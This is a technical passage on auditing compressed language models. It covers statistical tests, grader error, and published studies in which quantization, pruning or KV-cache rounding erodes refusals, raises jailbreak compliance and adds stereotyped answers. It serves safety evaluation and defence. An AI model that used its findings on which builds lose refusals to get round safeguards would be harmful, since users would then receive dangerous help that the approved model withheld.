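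Singh uses a looser 90% interval, which lowers the constant to 6.2. With a 2-point margin, Singh estimates that the test needs 2,164 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU but only 749 from the harder science benchmark GPQA. The number depends on the share of items that compressed models flip, typically 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, rather than on difficulty. Both question counts are minimums, because Singh presents them for a two-sided equivalence test with an 80% chance of passing, but the constant gives 80% only for a one-sided test and about 60% for a two-sided one.

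#### When there are no failures

The interval formula breaks down if the auditor sees no flips at all, because it gives a range from 0 to 0. The rule of three covers this case. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If an auditor runs 300 prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 such requests a month would fail on about 1,000 of them. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,000 prompts without a failure.

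The prompts also have to be independent. If someone wrote 50 prompts and reworded each six ways, the 300 results may provide little more information than 50 independent ones, which would put the limit near 6%. Kaplan's drift tests use six rewordings of each question, so they treat the question, not the rewording, as the unit. Ignoring this grouping can make results look far too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

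### Background noise

Some flips occur even without any optimization. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command at temperature 0, and 1.3% of about 25,000 answers flipped. Changing the engine, the number of chips or the type of GPU raised the flip rate to 2.4–2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

An auditor therefore needs a noise-floor run, which compares the reference deployment with itself on the same items. The 2.4% flip rate in the refusal example might be no higher than the rate in such a run. The evidence of harm is the imbalance between the two directions, 18 flips against 6, which a repeat of the reference should not show. If the optimized model runs on different hardware, running the approved artifact on that hardware too helps separate the effect of the hardware from that of the optimization.

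Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so any large change counts against it. They found that versions with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation. Kübler and colleagues object that a limit on flips can rule out a harmless change. In their tests, two 8-bit configurations of one model had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the one at 9.0% lost accuracy. For a release decision, Kübler and colleagues' argument seems stronger, although the flip rate still matters to customers who need answers to stay the same after an upgrade.

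#### Repeated sampling

Noise is much greater at the temperatures that most services use. At a temperature of 0.7, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model in Kaplan's optimization study reached the same outcome twice on only 31 of 40 hard problems, a flip rate of 22%.

Miller advises against testing at temperature 0 unless that is the setting under study. If a model answers a prompt one time in ten at the normal temperature, a test at temperature 0 could count it as a refusal, even though a user who sends it ten times at the normal temperature has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

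The better remedy is to draw several answers to each prompt from both deployments. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also adds variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of variance across many benchmarks and found that in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually adds more noise than choosing questions. On a set of 164 programming tasks, an unpaired test with single answers could detect a difference between two typical models only if it was at least 11 points. Pairing and averaging lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

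When an auditor collects five answers to each of 1,000 prompts from each deployment, answers to the same prompt are related, so they can't be counted as 5,000 independent results. The auditor instead calculates each prompt's refusal rate on both deployments, subtracts one from the other, and computes a confidence interval from the 1,000 differences. This replaces McNemar's test, which requires a single yes-or-no result per prompt from each deployment.

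The right interval also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of the same kind. The second is less certain because another set might have given a different result. An audit of refusals is normally about harmful requests in general, so its interval has to include that uncertainty.

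Kaplan's optimization study includes a noise-floor run by sampling the unmodified model twice for every prompt, and it compares each optimized version with the average of the two. To check that the test can detect real damage, the study also includes two versions whose losses Kaplan had measured earlier. The test detected both losses, though they were about twice what Kaplan had predicted.

### Grader errors

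A human or automated grader has to decide whether each answer is a refusal, and even a good grader can produce many false flips. If it mislabels 1% of answers at random, it will make about ten mistakes per deployment in the refusal example. Most will fall on different prompts in the two deployments, creating about 20 false flips, nearly as many as the 24 in the table. These should split fairly evenly between the two directions, so they mainly add noise rather than favour one deployment.

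Grading errors are worse when they affect one deployment more than the other. A grader that looks for "I can't help with that" will count a refusal worded differently as an answer, and an optimization might well change how the model words its refusals. Singh found that applying a different answer-extraction rule to the same outputs raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%.

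Many auditors use another language model as the grader. Kaplan argues that the grader's biases cancel in a paired comparison if they are the same for both deployments, unless the grader can't recognize the kind of change in behaviour. Keeping the biases the same requires using the same grader version and instructions for both. In the optimization study, regrading the same text gave the same score 86% of the time, and the grader accounted for only 8% of the variance in a paired comparison, so more prompts would have helped more than a better grader.

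Twenty-four flips are few enough for one person to read them all without knowing which deployment wrote each answer. The same reader should also check a sample of answers to the other 976 prompts, because a mislabelled answer can hide a flip as well as create one.

### Many tests at once

An audit may cover 20 benchmarks, languages or kinds of harm. If the auditor tests each for a loss at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's correction deals with this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Correcting for multiple tests can change conclusions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction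 for all 36 possible pairs.

Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. Pooling all the items works best when a loss is spread across the benchmarks, while looking for the largest standardized drop works best when the loss is limited to one. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, is a compromise between the two.

If an optimized model must pass every non-inferiority test, adding tests makes a good model more likely to fail. With an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. The auditor therefore needs larger samples or fewer, more important tests. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because adding tests doesn't make a damaged model more likely to pass them all.

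### Choosing margins by severity

Statistics can't determine how much loss is acceptable. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) calls a compressed model "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original's own variation between runs. That standard is reasonable for general quality, but the size of this variation is unrelated to how harmful a failure is.

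The effect of a 3-point margin depends on the test. On a mathematics benchmark where the reference scores 60%, a 3-point drop means losing one in 20 of the reference's correct answers. In the refusal example, the same margin would allow harmful answers to double, from 30 per 1,000 to 60. Writing a safety margin as a number of additional failures helps people judge it before they agree to it.

No published scale seems to tie margins for optimized models to the severity of failures. The Princeton comment cites aviation, where a system's reliability target depends on the consequences of its failure. An operator could do the same by allowing, for example, 3 points for formatting errors and 1 point for ordinary refusals. A net margin makes little sense for the worst failures, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or an agent that deletes a customer's database, because newly refusing six requests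 for insults doesn't make up for one usable weapon recipe. Those cases need their own prompts, enough of them for the rule of three to give a tolerable limit on the failure rate, and human review of every new failure. If two of the 18 lost refusals produced working instructions for a nerve agent, passing the 3-point margin wouldn't be enough to justify releasing the model.

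## Changes to the weights: quantization and pruning

Most of the safety research on quantized and pruned models dates from 2025 and 2026, and its results conflict. Some 4-bit models have lost most of their refusals, while others have lost almost none. How a quantizer rounds each weight explains part of the difference.

### How quantization works

A quantizer moves each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the operation as

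Q(x) = s · round((x − z)/s) + z.

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the zero-point z shifts the whole grid. In the symmetric form, z is zero. The file stores a small whole number for each weight, along with the scale used to convert it back into a weight.

Four bits can represent 16 integers, and a symmetric quantizer typically uses the 15 from −7 to 7. If the weights 0.12, −0.37, 0.05 and 1.40 share one scale, the largest must map to 7, so the scale is 1.40/7 = 0.2.

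| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored number | Restored weight | Restored weight if 1.40 were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.106 |
| −0.37 | −1.85 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 1.40 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 | – |

The outlier, 1.40, keeps its exact value, but 0.05 rounds to zero and 0.12 increases by two-thirds. Without the outlier, the scale would be 0.37/7, or about 0.053, and 0.05 would round to that value instead of zero.

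Quantizers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights its own scale. Smaller groups are more accurate but need more scales. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used mlx-lm, a tool for running models on Apple computers. Its default 4-bit format has groups of 64 weights. Each group also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, which add half a bit per weight, so the format takes 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 take 5 bits. The 70-billion-parameter example would take 39 gigabytes with groups of 64 and 44 with groups of 32, instead of 35.

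#### Weights only, or activations too

Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each request. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The chip reads the 4-bit weights, expands them and calculates in 16 bits, so the gain comes mainly from reading less data from memory. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, which lets the chip multiply 8-bit numbers directly. Red Hat measured both schemes on Llama 3.1 models in October 2024. W4A16 made single requests 2.4 times faster on average, while W8A8 made servers handling many requests 1.8 times faster.

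Activations are harder to round than weights because they change with every request, and a few can be far larger than the rest. When they share a scale, the large values force coarser rounding on the small ones. Dynamic methods choose the activation scales while the model runs, and static methods fix them in advance from sample text. SmoothQuant divides the large activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. This makes the activations easier to round and, in exact arithmetic, leaves the output unchanged.

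#### Choosing the rounded weights

Round-to-nearest, the method in the example, needs no data and treats every weight alike. GPTQ and AWQ, the two most common alternatives, need calibration data to measure the inputs each weight usually multiplies. This data is often about a hundred text passages.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in order, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to offset the error so far. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the weights that multiply large activations, because errors there distort the layer's output most. It scales those weights up before rounding, so that they lose less relative precision, and scales their inputs down to compensate.

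These three methods work on a finished model, while quantization-aware training continues training with simulated rounding so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Further training can also weaken safety behaviour. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Kharinaev and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which found that quantization-aware training damaged safety more readily than quantizing a finished model did.

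None of the standard methods tries to preserve refusals. GPTQ, for instance, keeps the error in a layer's output small,

E = ‖WX − Q(W)X‖²,

where W holds the weights and X the calibration inputs. Calibration text is often ordinary prose, such as Wikipedia articles. A layer can reproduce its output on such text almost perfectly and still respond differently to the unusual inputs that ought to trigger a refusal. Wee and colleagues make this mismatch the basis of their own method, described below.

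### Why "4-bit" doesn't identify a build

An operator could use the label "Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit" for models of very different quality. Wee and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to W4A4, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. The original had a perplexity of 7.2 (lower is better). Round-to-nearest raised it to 118 and GPTQ to 61, which left both models close to useless. OSTQuant, which rotates and rescales the numbers before rounding, raised it only to 8.3. Red Hat's W4A16 version of the same model, which keeps activations at 16 bits, retained over 99% of the original's average score on a standard set of benchmarks.

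An auditor can't tell from the method's name and the file size whether a quantized model works. Kaya built GPTQ versions of two small models with the same tool at the same 4.5 bits per weight. The Llama 3.2 3B version worked, but the Qwen2.5-3B version was broken. It gave each token of the original model's own answers a probability roughly 11,000 times lower on average, whereas AWQ lowered it by about 8%.

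The release record therefore has to include the method and activation precision, as well as the recipe, tool and calibration details in the sample above.

### Lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports the largest losses. It compared 45 compressed builds of six models, none above the 7-billion-parameter class, with their baselines. In nine builds, a quality score stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop in refusals, 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, although the similarity of its answers to the reference answers rose by over 8 points. A team that tested quality first, and safety only if quality had dropped, would have released both builds without testing safety.

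The GGUF builds did better. None of the six in the popular Q4_K_M format changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as measured by an automated judge, though one failed the paper's other checks. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's about 90% of the time, and every build classed as dangerous was still classed that way. No human checked the labels, but grading errors are unlikely to explain losses of 60 points.

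The measured effect of quantization on safety also depends on the type of test. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, with AWQ and with a plain 4-bit method. On multiple-choice tests, safety topics did no worse than general knowledge. When the model had to write its own answers, the plain 4-bit build complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%, while its score for following ordinary instructions fell by only 1 point. Its compliance with other unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. With 300 prompts per test and no paired analysis, the 11-point rise is hard to attribute to chance, but the 4-point rise could be noise. Under AWQ, compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly.

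Safety tests run only in English can miss some of the damage that quantization does in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues tested five quantization methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. With GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell by 4.6 percentage points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drops were 0.1, 6.8 and 9.1 points. The researchers counted nonsensical answers separately, so some of the lost safe answers may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice.

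### New stereotyped answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, measured bias with 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark whose ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer. A question might mention two people of different ages and ask which one is bad with computers, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. They asked each question five times at every precision. Of the questions on which the uncompressed model never gave the stereotyped answer, they counted how many got a stereotyped answer at least once after compression.

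| Model | New bias at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Chance explains little of the 3-bit result. A question needs only one stereotyped answer in five to count, so random sampling alone will make a few count, but with the 8-bit builds fewer than 1% did.

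Perplexity was a poor guide to bias. Of the three builds, Mistral had by far the smallest rise in perplexity at 3 bits, yet it developed new bias about three times as often as Qwen.

Across the three models, the share of "can't tell" answers fell from 76% at full precision to 63% at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal interpret this as a loss of the trained habit of withholding judgement, so the model falls back on associations from its original training data. However, on questions where the uncompressed models nearly always gave the stereotyped answer, compression reduced its share from 96% to 71%. This fits a simpler explanation. Rounding seems to disturb answers in both directions, and bias rises on average because the models started with many more unbiased answers than biased ones.

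### Builds that lost little

In 2024, Red Hat responded to users' distrust of quantized models by running over half a million evaluations on Llama 3.1. It tested the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter models in two W8A8 formats and in W4A16. On a harder set of benchmarks, every quantized model kept at least 96% of the original's average score, and typically close to 99%. On programming tasks, 8-bit models kept 99.9% and 4-bit models 98.9%. Red Hat attributed users' bad results partly to poorly tuned quantization and to some models' sensitivity to the chat template's format. The evaluation is good evidence about capability in larger models than the safety studies tested, but Red Hat reported no refusal tests.

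*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found that quantization barely changed the share of harmful answers. The study ran 313 forbidden prompts on six models of up to 9 billion parameters, at full precision, at 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format with grid points spaced to suit the usual distribution of weights. The share of harmful answers never moved by more than 3 percentage points. At 4 bits it didn't rise for any model, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 6.7% to 5.4%.

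They also examined the models' internal state before the first word of the answer, measuring how much more strongly dangerous prompts evoked words about risk and refusal than harmless prompts did. The difference hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits it shrank in Qwen3-1.7B, and in the larger Qwen models words of agreement became more prominent on dangerous prompts. Those shifts might make the models easier to jailbreak (to get around their refusals by wording a prompt a certain way), but the study measured only correlations and doesn't show that they do.

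The evidence for 8 bits is more consistent. After correction for multiple tests, none of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant change in the rate of harmful answers, and the two dynamic 8-bit methods that Al Hakim and colleagues tried stayed close to full precision on most tests. But only 7 to 35% of replies from Kaya's 8-bit builds matched the original's word for word, depending on the model, and the grader's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. An operator can reasonably choose 8 bits to reduce risk, but not to keep outputs identical.

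Even 8-bit quantization can fail badly with some combinations of model and method. SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits throughout, worked on Llama and Qwen but made Gemma 7B produce only invalid or irrelevant answers.

### Why the findings conflict

Kaya applied the same 4-bit rounding to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and got three different results. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on those prompts. But when Kaya began each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before rounding. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

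The Llama build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm. For Qwen2.5-3B, the size of the increase depends on the grader. Kaya personally read 400 pairs of answers and estimated the increase at 19 points, with an interval from 6 to 33. Many replies hit the length limit just as they began to comply, and the automated grader counted fewer of those as harmful than Kaya did.

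#### The exact rounding error

Any disturbance of the weights as large as the rounding errors might push a particular model the same way, or the exact pattern of errors might matter. To find out, Kaya made copies of the two affected models with errors of the same size in other patterns. Some copies had the real rounding errors shuffled within each group, some had random noise, and one had every error reversed in sign.

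The shuffled and random copies changed little on average, by +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, but individual Llama copies ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. Reversing the errors reversed the estimated direction of the effect, and doubling them made the effect larger. The direction in which refusals move therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding error, which varies with the method, the group size and the calibration text.

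The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. The three shuffled copies of Llama averaged nearly half the real drop, which suggests that part of Llama's shift is a general response to disturbance. Six random copies per model is also a small sample.

Another of Kaya's results suggests that auditors who rely on quick checks could miss changes in how a model responds to jailbreaks. With the rounding error cut in half, Llama's predictions changed by about 0.5% per token, probably too little for a perplexity test to detect, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

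#### Different builds, prompts and graders

If the exact error matters, two studies can get different results for the same model without either being wrong. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ build complied 5 points less often. The studies used different quantization software, and the first tested plain harmful requests while Kaya tested jailbreaks, so we can't tell from the published results which of these caused the difference. Their results agree for Q4_K_M, which produced no significant change in either of Kaya's tests. That's mildly encouraging, but Kaya found nothing that predicts which builds' behavior will change.

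Graders also misjudge the output of broken models. In the tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78% at 4 bits. But 42% of its answers had become repetitive loops, up from 3%. Much of the increase may therefore come from loops that the judge didn't classify as refusals. The broken Gemma build scored 100% on two measures of successful attacks for a similar reason, and Al Hakim and colleagues left it out of their later analysis.

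Model size probably matters too. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a finding by Kharinaev and colleagues that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. The safety results quoted here all come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Losses may be smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model, but these studies can't replace a test of that model.

### Repairing a quantized model

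Al Hakim and colleagues keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and round only the rest. For safety, they score each weight θ as

score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_general(θ).

Each I is the average squared gradient, which measures how much a small change in a weight affects the model's error on a set of examples. The safety examples are harmful requests and the general ones are ordinary instructions, so a weight scores highly if it matters for safety and little for anything else. The constant β sets the balance between the two. The method adds a similar score for fairness and protects the weights with the highest totals.

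With 60% of the weights protected, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 66% of the harmful requests in Korean and 89% of those in Arabic. The rates were 10% and 25% with ordinary AWQ, and 15% and 32% for the uncompressed model.

These gains require more memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the other 40% at 4 gives an average of 11.2 bits, so the model is larger than an 8-bit one, and simple 8-bit methods had already lost little. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On one English test, the share of harmful answers then stayed below the original model's (4.8% against 6.1%), but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

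The repaired model also behaves very differently from the approved one, as its Arabic result rose from 32% to 89%. That rise may be welcome, but an auditor would want to know how many harmless Arabic requests the model now refuses.

Wee and colleagues change what the quantizer optimizes. Their method compares the quantized model with two references, the finished chat model and the raw pre-trained model from before safety training. It minimizes

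L = D_chat − α · D_raw,

where D_chat is the KL divergence from the chat model on its likeliest tokens, and D_raw is the divergence from the raw model on the tokens where the two references differ most. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the safe model and the second pushes it away from the unsafe one. The best setting was α = 0.75. At W4A4, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on a multiple-choice safety test, compared with 57.5% for the best rival method and 62.6% for the original. For Qwen2-7B the gain over the best rival was only 0.3 points. The method takes about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, 4 more than the method it builds on, so the cost is no obstacle. But choosing the safe option in a quiz is different from refusing a request, and this test measures only the quiz.

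Developers can also give the model extra safety training before compressing it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that quantization made attacks on Llama 3 8B more successful, especially at W4A4 (4-bit weights and activations), and that this training reduced the attacks' success rate. The retrained checkpoint needs its own approval.

Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair this damage, choosing the settings of an 8-bit quantizer so that the network again separates harmful from harmless requests internally. Averaged over fine-tuning data with different amounts of harmful material, the harmful score fell from 37% to 8% with almost no loss of task accuracy. Quantization can therefore change behaviour deliberately as well as accidentally, so the release record should state what the quantizer optimized.

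### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights anywhere in the model to zero, which rarely speeds up inference on ordinary chips. 2:4 pruning sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, a regular pattern that lets some Nvidia chips skip the zeros. Layer pruning deletes whole layers.

The simplest way to choose individual weights is to remove the smallest. Methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda also use calibration text to estimate how much each weight affects the output. For whole layers, a common measure is Block Influence,

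BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x is the vector that enters the layer for a given token, y is the vector that leaves it, and the average runs over the tokens of a calibration text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the influence is 0.04. The operator removes the layers with the lowest scores. But a layer that hardly changes most tokens may still be essential for a few of them, and an average over ordinary text won't reveal that.

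#### What pruned models lose

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) used Block Influence to remove between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. All four kept at most 7% of their original scores on calling software tools and on school mathematics. Llama 3.2 1B could no longer make any correct tool calls after losing only 2 of its 16 layers. The share of unsafe prompts refused fell in every model, from a range of 66% to 97% before pruning to 29% to 51% after it. The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and didn't check whether the other answers were harmful. Many probably weren't, given how much ability the models had lost.

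*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes measurements of ordinary pruning on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Version | Successful jailbreaks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7% | 71.8% | 80.1% |
| SparseGPT, 20% of weights removed | 9.0% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 17.3% | 66.3% | 68.5% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 25.0% | 55.9% | 39.5% |
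| Smallest weights, 50% removed | 5.7% | 51.3% | 0.0% |

The last three versions all lack half their weights. The 2:4 pattern did more damage than letting the same method choose freely which weights to remove, which makes sense because the pattern removes two weights from every group of four, even when all four are important. A safety score means little without a capability score. The version in the last row had the fewest successful jailbreaks, but it solved none of the mathematics problems and was probably too damaged to give harmful help either.

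Pruning can also strengthen refusals, and some researchers remove weights for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat, and the pruned model resisted 91.6% of jailbreak attempts, slightly more than the unpruned model did with an added safety prompt. With the same approach, Vicuna 7B, a model with weak refusals, resisted only 6.3%. Knowing that a model is 50% pruned, like knowing that it is 4-bit, therefore reveals little about its safety.

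#### Retraining after pruning

Because pruning does so much damage, operators usually retrain the model briefly afterwards. The retrained model depends on the retraining data as well as on the approved weights. Dhoka and colleagues retrained their pruned models on answers written by the unpruned ones, using a million tokens in most runs. Tool-calling scores recovered to 54–99% of the original, but mathematics scores recovered to only 10–55%.

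The pruned Qwen model's refusal rates depended on the data used to retrain it. Before pruning, the model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining on an even mixture of tasks that included safety examples, it again refused harmless requests too often. When retrained on a different mixture without safety examples, the pruned model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

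A combined score can hide a change that large. The researchers' "balanced" measure averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the answer rate on harmless ones. The original model scores (97 + 49)/2 = 73, and the retrained model scores (50 + 94)/2 = 72. By that measure safety looks almost unchanged, although the retrained model answers half of the unsafe prompts and the original answered 3%.

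A pruned and retrained model is thus a new model that shares many of its weights with the approved one. The non-inferiority tests above still help show what it lost. But retraining may have introduced behaviors that a comparison with the approved model wouldn't test for, so the new model needs a full evaluation, like any other newly trained model.

### Checking the final file

The auditor should test the final model file, after all pruning, retraining and quantization, in the engine that will serve it. A test between two steps misses any damage from the second. If the engine quantizes the weights as it loads them, the auditor should test the running server. Testing the final version matters even more for weights from an untrusted source because, as noted above, they can behave well until someone compresses them.

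1. Look for a broken build first. Measure perplexity on answers from the reference deployment, read a few dozen new answers, and count repetition. Agnihotri and colleagues flag an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones. A build that fails here doesn't need further tests, but a pass shows nothing about refusals.

2. Run complete tasks from the service's real work. Mathematics and tool calls deserve priority because they collapsed in all four of the layer-pruned models.

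3. Measure refusals on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. Report the four rates separately, for every language the service supports. Grade nonsense as its own category, neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

4. For bias, ask questions that the model can't answer from the information given. Repeat each one several times and count the questions whose answers changed as well as the average.

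5. Put an 8-bit build through the same tests as a control. If it flips as many answers as the 4-bit build and in the same balance, the 4-bit rounding probably isn't doing anything special. If only the 4-bit build shifts in one direction, it probably is.

6. Repeat the safety tests for every new build, even if the only change is the calibration text, the group size or the version of the quantization tool. With a different rounding error, the new build could move refusals in the opposite direction from the last one.

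## The KV cache: lower precision, eviction and reuse

An operator can serve exactly the approved weights and still change the model's answers by altering the KV cache. The engine builds the cache while it handles requests, so the auditor has no approved file to compare it with and has to work from the server's settings and tests on the running system.

### What the cache holds

To compare a new token with the stored keys, each layer computes a query vector q for it. Earlier token i, with key k(i), then gets the weight

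w(i) = exp(q · k(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q · k(j)/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the stored tokens. The layer adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so the keys determine how much each earlier token counts and the values determine what it contributes.

AWS's *KV Cache Quantization* gives the cache size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number. For the 70-billion-parameter example, that is 327,680 bytes at 16 bits, the 0.33 megabytes calculated earlier. A context of 32,768 tokens takes 10.7 gigabytes at 16 bits and about half that at 8 bits. Four such contexts need 43 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the model's 4-bit weights.

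### Lower precision

Rounding the cache works much like rounding the weights. The operator can test rounded weights in advance, but the model computes the cached values from each user's text, and an unusual prompt can produce values unlike any in the calibration data.

The result depends on which numbers share a scale. Each vector in the example has 128 numbers, called channels, and a few channels are often far larger than the rest. As with weights, these outliers force coarse rounding on any smaller numbers that share their scale. Per-channel scaling avoids this by giving each channel its own scale across many tokens. Per-token scales are more convenient because the engine can compute them as it writes each token. vLLM has a mode that computes a separate per-token scale for each attention head.

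Errors in the keys usually matter more than errors in the values. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 0 before the softmax, which gives them weights of 88% and 12%. If rounding the first key lowers its score to 1, both weights change, to 73% and 27%. An error in a value affects the output only in proportion to that token's weight, and errors from different tokens partly cancel.

#### Lost refusals at low precision

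The most detailed safety study of cache quantization is *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026). They left the weights at 16 bits, rounded only the cache, and ran 1,894 prompts from five test sets on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. The table gives this share for six of the models on 520 harmful requests, along with perplexity.

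| Model | Refusals lost at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits | Perplexity at 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.5 | 44,985 | 69,767 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.9 | 7.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.4 | 7.2 | 31.0 |
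| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.7 | 4.1 | 13.5 |

No precision below 8 bits was safe for every model. Refusals collapsed at 6 bits and below in Qwen2.5-7B, but only at 2 bits in Gemma. Other abilities can deteriorate at higher precision. At 8 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept almost all its refusals, but the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction fell from 69.5% to 59.9%.

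Perplexity reveals the damage in some models but not in others, although Xu and colleagues conclude that it can't. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity reached 1,803 at 6 bits, so even a crude check would have rejected that build. Llama's perplexity rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, while the model lost hardly any refusals. The clearest case of damage that perplexity missed is Mistral-7B at 4 bits, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

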